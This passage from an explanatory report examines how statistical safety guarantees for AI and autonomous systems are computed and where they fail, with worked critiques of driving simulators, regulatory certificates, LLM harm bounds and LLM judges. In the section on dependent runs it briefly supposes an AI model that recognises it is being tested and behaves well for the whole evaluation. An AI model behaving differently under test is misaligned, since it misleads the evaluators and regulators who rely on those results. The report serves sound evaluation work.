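Automatic repair loops also need to divide δ across rounds. The counterexample search by Curcio and colleagues calls the verifier with the same δ in every round, and their proof that the final controller is certified covers only the last call. The schedule would repair the proof, and the number of scenarios it requires grows slowly. With ε and δ both at 1%, it requires 508 clean scenarios in the first round, 966 in the tenth and 1,425 in the hundredth. Curcio and colleagues used enough scenarios in their experiments to meet the schedule's requirement in each of the first eleven rounds.

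## Checking a published guarantee

A reader can check most published guarantees with six questions and a short calculation. The questions about failures and test conditions come first, because a bound can be calculated correctly and still describe the wrong event.

1. What counts as a failure, and who or what detects it?
2. What is one run, and which distribution do the runs come from? The bound holds for that distribution only.
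3. Which number is the failure bound and which is the error of the procedure? The letters are no guide, so the reader has to find each number's place in the formula.
4. What did the testers fix before they saw the data? They should have fixed the system, the number of runs, the number of failures allowed, and any region or threshold that the claim mentions.
5. How many bounds did they compute? If they computed several and reported the best, they had to divide δ among all of them.
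6. What does the proof assume? Common assumptions are independent runs, correct labels and normally distributed scores.

The reader can then recompute the bound from the number of runs n, the number of failures and δ. If no run failed, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). Otherwise, it is the exact binomial bound. A published figure well below this may come from an unsound interval in the testing tool, or from a marginal guarantee misquoted as a two-level one. A buyer cannot work out from even a correct figure what share of certified systems are bad.

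For AI models, the first two questions matter most. Kaur notes that a measured harm rate depends on the model, how testers try to provoke harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling plan. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) answers the fifth question well. Its method chooses among N candidate prompts for a language model that screens out malicious inputs. It computes a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of attacks that each prompt misses, and divides the allowed error probability among all N prompts, including those that fail. It then uses separate, harmless inputs to choose the most useful of the prompts that passed.

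### A learned stand-in for a driving system

QuantiVA checks automated driving systems in simulation. Its developers say it can show, for example, "with 99.9% confidence" that a car is collision-free with probability at least 99% in an emergency-braking scenario. The failure bound ε is therefore 0.01, and the procedure's error, which they call η, is 0.001. They applied the method to the Interfuser driving system in the CARLA simulator.

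A failure means that the car comes within 0.2 metres of another road user at any moment of the simulation. Stopping in the middle of the road for no reason therefore does not in itself count as a failure, though a driver behind the car might well consider it one. Interfuser sometimes stopped this way because it braked for red lights that were still far away, and once for a red light that did not exist.

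Each run simulates a particular manoeuvre, described by twelve parameters such as the other car's speed, the density of the fog and the height of the sun. The developers assume that the simulator always gives the same result for the same parameters, so the only randomness is in the choice of parameters. The 99% is a share of parameter settings drawn uniformly from fixed ranges, not of the emergencies that cars meet on roads. The developers say that the method cannot yet be applied directly to real driving.

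The uniform draw can make the system look safer than it is. In one pedestrian-crossing scenario, Interfuser came too close more often in clear air than in thick fog, perhaps because it drives more cautiously when visibility is poor. The test weights the two conditions equally, although clear air is far more common on most roads. Even with a perfect simulator, the failure rate in ordinary traffic could then be higher than in the test.

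The learned stand-in is a small neural network that predicts how close the car will come to another road user. QuantiVA uses it in three steps:

1. Train the network on simulation results.
2. Simulate K scenarios and record the network's largest error, λ.
3. Use verification software to prove that the network's prediction minus λ is at least 0.2 metres for every combination of parameters in the ranges.

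Both probabilities come from step 2, which sets one threshold, λ, at the largest of K errors. The zero-failure formula therefore applies, and 688 simulations are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. With 99.9% confidence, the network is wrong by more than λ in at most 1% of scenarios. Step 3 is a proof, so it adds no sampling error, and in all the other scenarios the real distance is at least 0.2 metres.

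The stand-in does not improve ε or η. If the proof in step 3 succeeds, all K simulated scenarios must have been safe, because in each one the real distance was within λ of the prediction. A zero-failure test on those K scenarios would support the same claim without any network. QuantiVA relies on this when the proof fails but no simulation did, and reports a weaker verdict, "PAC safe", with the same ε and η.

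The developers tested two versions of the emergency-braking scenario, and the proof covered the whole range of parameters in only one. In the other, the network's largest error was 8.21 metres, so the proof would have needed a predicted gap of at least 8.41 metres everywhere. It succeeded only for the half of the range with the sun higher in the sky, where the largest error was 1.32 metres. For that version's whole range, the 99% figure is based only on the clean simulations.

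The network is more useful for finding where failures may occur. The developers also spent up to 14 days searching for failures with a genetic algorithm, which creates new scenarios from the most dangerous ones so far. In one scenario that QuantiVA had classified as PAC safe, where the car follows a pedestrian, the search found 6 failures in about 3,150 simulations, none of them in the region that the proof covered. The developers conclude that the failure rate under uniform draws must be lower than 6 in 3,150, because the search favours dangerous scenarios. That is plausible, but it does not prove a bound, because a search can also get stuck in a safe region.

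QuantiVA's guarantee is weak on the fourth and fifth questions. QuantiVA trains the network in up to six rounds, then splits the range in half along the most influential parameter and repeats the process on each half and then each quarter. That allows 42 checks per scenario, each with an error of 0.001, so the union bound guarantees only 95.8% confidence that none of a scenario's checks gives a false result.

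The scenarios that set λ also have to be fresh uniform draws, as in the holdout method, because the network's 3,251 weights were adjusted on the training scenarios. QuantiVA picks some of those training scenarios near the network's worst errors, so they are not uniform draws. The developers have published their code, so a reader can check which scenarios set λ.

### A "definitive" bound for regulators

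Levy and Perl propose a two-stage certificate for high-risk AI systems. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of input disturbances, ε. The developer then computes a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is at most δ. Their δ = 10⁻⁹ is a limit on the failure probability. The error probability of the procedure is α, which is 0.01 in their example. Readers used to seeing δ for the procedure's error probability could mistake 10⁻⁹ for near-certainty about the test. Levy and Perl also use δ for a limit on the network's scores when they describe the statistical tool.

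Their case study is an automatic braking system whose neural network has to recognise pedestrians. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw n images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Disturb each image at random many times, for example with glare or sensor noise, and record the network's highest score for a wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores look normally distributed, and transform them if they don't.
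4. Fit a normal curve and read from it the chance that a wrong answer's score crosses the limit.
5. Average this chance over the n images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Step 1 excludes some of the most important failures. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in undisturbed images, the certificate does not count those misses, because those images never enter the test.

The confidence level enters only at step 5, where Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the average over the drawn images and the average over all images. If the fitted curve makes every score too favourable, both averages are too favourable, and α does not account for that error.

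The curve can be badly wrong about rare failures. Suppose a tester disturbs 100 images 1,000 times each, and the wrong answers' scores follow a normal curve whose mean is six standard deviations below the limit. The curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. Suppose also that one disturbance in a million triggers a separate fault that causes a failure. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100,000 disturbances triggers it, in which case the scores still look normal even though the true failure probability is about a thousand times the estimate.

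Levy and Perl cite comparisons of the tool with exact answers. On networks of about 300 neurons, it differed from an exact count by less than 1%. In a test of a language model with random typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, where the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. These estimates are accurate for failure rates of about 6%, but the second overstated robustness by 0.1 percentage points, which is a million times Levy and Perl's proposed threshold of 10⁻⁹.

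Without the curve, the threshold is impractical to verify. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the number of images in advance. For a bound of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images even if the average score is zero, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. The threshold is also per hour of operation, while the test bounds failures per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the limit per image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ if any single error counted as a failure.

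The scheme allows for several kinds of disturbance by weighting each one by how often it is expected to occur in use. These weights are estimates, and α does not cover errors in them either. If glare is twice as common as the developer assumed, it causes twice as many failures.

Levy and Perl acknowledge many of these problems. They write that the true failure rate can always exceed the certified threshold with probability α, which is hard to reconcile with "definitive". They note that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. They say that the guarantee fails if the scores are not normal, which often happens when the disturbances are typing errors. They warn that the tools are academic and untested by industry, that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, and that using Hoeffding's inequality may lead to rejecting systems that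 are safe enough.

If the scores are not normal, the suggested fix is to narrow the range of disturbances until they are, and to flag the part of the range left uncertified. The certificate then covers a smaller range than the authority set. Each new range also gives the scores another chance to pass the normality test by luck.

They argue for a public threshold on grounds that do not depend on the normal curve. Engineering cannot determine how many failures a society should accept, so they want a public authority to set the limit before testing and publish a justification that affected people can contest. A developer then cannot relax the limit after seeing the results. They compare the decision with speed limits, which allow some accidents in return for mobility, and with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In their view, the EU's AI Act and the risk framework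 from NIST, the US standards institute, call for developers to control risk without specifying how much is acceptable.

An authority could adopt this proposal and use the exact binomial bound instead. It would also have to fix the confidence level, which the scheme's first stage leaves out. For a failure bound of 0.001, a developer who chose 50% confidence instead of 99% would need only 693 clean runs instead of 4,603. Levy and Perl also say that a repeated test either confirms or defeats a certificate. Because the samples are random, a repeated test can fail a good system or pass a bad one, so the authority would need a rule for conflicting results.

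### A language model pipeline with no failures in 604 cases

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a guarantee for a system that uses language models to turn written descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for modelling engineered systems. A checking tool looks for errors in the output, and a language model revises it until the tool finds none. All 604 test cases ended without errors. The paper concludes, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.5%.

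The arithmetic is right. The exact one-sided bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/604), or 0.495%. The paper also names the distribution, a mixture of cases run on four language models, and says the result does not extend to arbitrary descriptions.

In this test, a failure is a case that never reaches zero errors in the checking tool. A model of a pump can follow the rules of SysML v2 and still describe the wrong pump. A buyer who wants correct translations would need people to compare the outputs with the original descriptions, or some other way to detect such errors.

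One run is the whole loop of attempts, so a user who allows fewer revisions than the test did may see failures that could not have appeared in the 604 cases. The 604 cases also count as one campaign only if the developers did not change the loop partway through.

The mixture matters to a customer who uses only one of the four models. If each model handled a quarter of the cases, the average failure rate could be 0.495% with one model failing 1.98% of the time and the others never failing. The 151 cases for one model alone give nearly the same limit, 1.96%.

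The runs may not be independent either. The number 604 is four times 151, which suggests that each of 151 descriptions went to all four models. A description that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others. If the four models always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 151 independent runs, and the bound for the mixture would also rise to 1.96%.

#### Which prompts the bound covers

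In other certificates for language models, the probability is over very different things. *Lumos* (2025) describes a common form, in which the tester writes a distribution of prompts, such as prompts meant to elicit harm, and bounds the share of safe responses. A different distribution of harmful prompts could give a different share.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes a single prompt. One run is one sampled answer, and p is the chance that the answer is harmful. In the paper's example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Temperature is a setting that controls how much the model varies its word choices. A certificate for one prompt at one temperature does not apply to any other temperature or prompt.

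The algorithm also computes a lower limit on p that involves no δ. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, so a computer can calculate the probability of any complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. The algorithm steers the model towards harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Since there may be others, p is at least this sum. If the sum exceeds the failure bound on a certificate for the same prompt and settings, the certificate is false.

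*BEAVER* (2025) combines the two approaches. For each prompt, it calculates reliable limits on the probability of a bad answer without sampling. It then draws 300 prompts and uses Clopper-Pearson to estimate how many prompts are risky. In a test on leaked Enron emails, a prompt counted as risky if the model revealed a leaked address more than 10% of the time. The intervals for the five models overlapped, so the test could not show which model leaked least. Raising the confidence to 99% reduced the lower limits by one to two percentage points.

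All these certificates need a way to identify bad answers. Nazeri and colleagues allow a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Their proofs assume this check is correct, so none of their limits account for its mistakes.

### Wrong or missing failure labels

δ does not cover the chance that somebody recorded the results of the test runs incorrectly. Language models now judge many of the answers that other language models give, so this gap affects a growing share of certificates.

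*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a judge by two rates. The true positive rate t is the chance that the judge flags a real failure, and the false positive rate f is the chance that it flags a good answer. If p is the true failure probability, the judge flags a share

t·p + f·(1 − p)

of all answers. Suppose the judge flags 3% of answers. If it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, p is about 1.3%. If it catches 80% and never flags a good answer, p is 3.75%. The same 3% can therefore come from systems whose failure rates differ by a factor of three.

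Testers can estimate both of the judge's error rates from a small set of answers that people have also labelled, but the estimate is uncertain and needs a share of the error probability δ. For a model that refuses all 520 AdvBench requests, the bound of 0.57% at 95% confidence assumes a perfect judge. Suppose people identify 50 harmful answers and the judge catches 45 of them. Half of the 5% error probability covers the judge's true positive rate, which is then at least 78.2%. The other half covers the judge's long-run flag rate on the model's answers, which is at most 0.71%. Dividing 0.71% by 0.782 gives a failure bound of 0.90%.

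*Noisy but Valid* tests whether p exceeds a limit, accounting for the uncertainty about the two rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates p by combining a few human labels with many labels from a judge. Both need the judge to make mistakes at the same rates on the human-labelled answers as on the rest. If the 50 harmful answers were blatant and the model's real failures are subtle, the 78.2% is too high.

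A guarantee on the judge's overall accuracy is not enough when failures are rare. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets a judge decline to answer when it is uncertain, and sets the cutoff so that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a chosen share of its remaining verdicts are wrong. This works well for the paper's purpose of deciding whether answers are correct. But if 0.5% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer harmless is wrong only 0.5% of the time, even though it misses every harmful answer.

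#### Records that leave out the type of failure

An accurate record can still be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor in an automated car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger, but many logs record only that it failed. They compare assessors who know the type of each failure with assessors who don't. All the assessors start out 90% sure that the monitor's failure probability is at most about one in ten billion, and each uses the worst prior consistent with their stated beliefs.

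Until the monitor fails, an assessor who knows the type and one who ignores it need the same number of clean decisions to reach 95% confidence. If the monitor then fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions, the assessor who ignores the type needs about 10 billion more to return to 95%, while the one who knows it needs about 10 trillion more.

The larger figure also requires evidence that each type of failure has some minimum probability. Without that evidence, an assessor who knows the type of failure can never regain any confidence, because the favourable monitors in the worst prior never make that type of error.

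The result is surprising because the assessor who ignores failure types also uses a worst-case method. But that method finds the worst prior only for the data it is given, and those data omit the failure types, which would have made the conclusion worse. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, there are three combinations to check.

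The guarantee does not account for wrong labels, and in its setting the correct label can be hard to determine. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody knows whether there would have been a crash without the braking. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, but the label then depends on the simulation.

### Runs that depend on each other

Runs may depend on each other because one failure corrupts the system's memory, difficult conditions come in clusters, or all the test inputs came from the same faulty generator. Kaur considers another possibility, in which an AI model works out that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation. Thousands of clean answers could then reflect a single decision to behave well.

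*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* models dependence with two parameters, the failure probability p and the chance λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the runs are independent. If λ is 1, every run has the same result as the first, so a system with p just above 0.0001 passes a test of any length with probability 0.9999. If the runs were independent, the same system would pass a test of 46,050 runs with probability 0.01.

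An assessor rarely believes that λ is exactly 1, but may not be able to rule it out. If the test inputs are all unrepresentatively easy, or the failure detector does not work, the results look the same as if λ were 1. The companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, gives an example in which an assessor sees 100,000 runs without a failure and wants a bound with 99% posterior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the system has some faults and that the runs are independent, the bound is 0.000047. With a prior probability of 0.35% that the runs are positively correlated, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

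The bound rises abruptly. The next table gives the results of the paper's formula for an assessor who starts 70% sure that p is at most 0.00001. This starting belief reproduces the 0.000047, but the value in the last row is higher than the paper's 0.1.

| Prior doubt about independence | 99% bound after 100,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| none | 0.000047 |
| 0.1% | 0.000052 |
| 0.2% | 0.000062 |
| 0.25% | 0.000080 |
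| 0.3% | 0.13 |
| 0.35% | 0.26 |

The jump occurs because clean runs change the weights of the competing explanations. A system with p = 0.00001 passes 100,000 independent runs with probability 0.37, so the weight of the favourable belief falls from 0.7 to about 0.26. For 99% confidence, all the unfavourable explanations together may weigh at most 1/99 of that, or 0.0026. Clean runs barely reduce the weight of the doubt, because a system whose runs all go the same way would nearly always pass. Once the doubt exceeds 0.26%, only a very large bound reaches 99% confidence.

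Longer testing makes this worse. After 200,000 clean runs, the favourable belief has shrunk to 0.095, and the doubt must be below 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* shows the same pattern for three assessors with complete priors and a 5% doubt. Their worst-case confidence in a bound of 0.0001 rises as clean runs accumulate, then falls towards zero.

Evidence that the system has no faults helps, and so does evidence that the test runs are independent. Runs without failure do not weaken an assessor's belief that the system may have no faults. An assessor who is 70% sure that the system has no faults and has a 5% doubt about independence can reach at most 93.3% confidence, however long the test. To reach 99%, the same assessor's doubt about independence would have to be below 0.71%.

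The other helpful evidence is a few failures. In the worst case, every run has the same result, so a single failure among many successes rules that case out. Confidence can then approach certainty, although this takes far more runs than it would if the runs were independent and none had failed. Without such evidence, more runs of the same test do not help, and the assessor should instead check the input generator and the failure detector.

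### A test distribution unlike real use

When the test distribution differs from real use, the reader can sometimes calculate how much weaker the bound becomes.

To apply a test's bound to real use, the reader needs to know the largest factor w by which any situation is more common in use than in the test. If every situation in use also occurs in the test, the failure probability in use is at most w times the failure probability in the test. Suppose a driving test draws weather uniformly, as QuantiVA does, and dry daylight, the most under-represented condition, is four times as common on real roads as in the test. A 1% bound from the test then becomes a 4% bound on real roads, even if every failure happens in dry daylight.

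The bound does not cover situations that never occur in the test. Suppose 0.5% of real uses fall outside the tested conditions, the rest follow the test distribution, and ε is 0.001. By the worst-case formula x + y − xy, the failure probability in use can reach about 0.006, about six times the certified bound. More test runs, even if none fails, can reduce ε but cannot lower this limit below 0.005.

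Both calculations need numbers that the test campaign does not provide. Operators have to measure how often each condition occurs in use, and they can only estimate the share of conditions that nobody thought of. Salako and Muhammad suggest keeping a separate record for each narrow set of conditions, such as dry urban streets in daylight at 10 to 15 metres a second with one software version. The runs in each record are more alike, but the bound applies only under those conditions, so the operator needs another record if the car leaves that speed range, the weather changes or the manufacturer updates the software.
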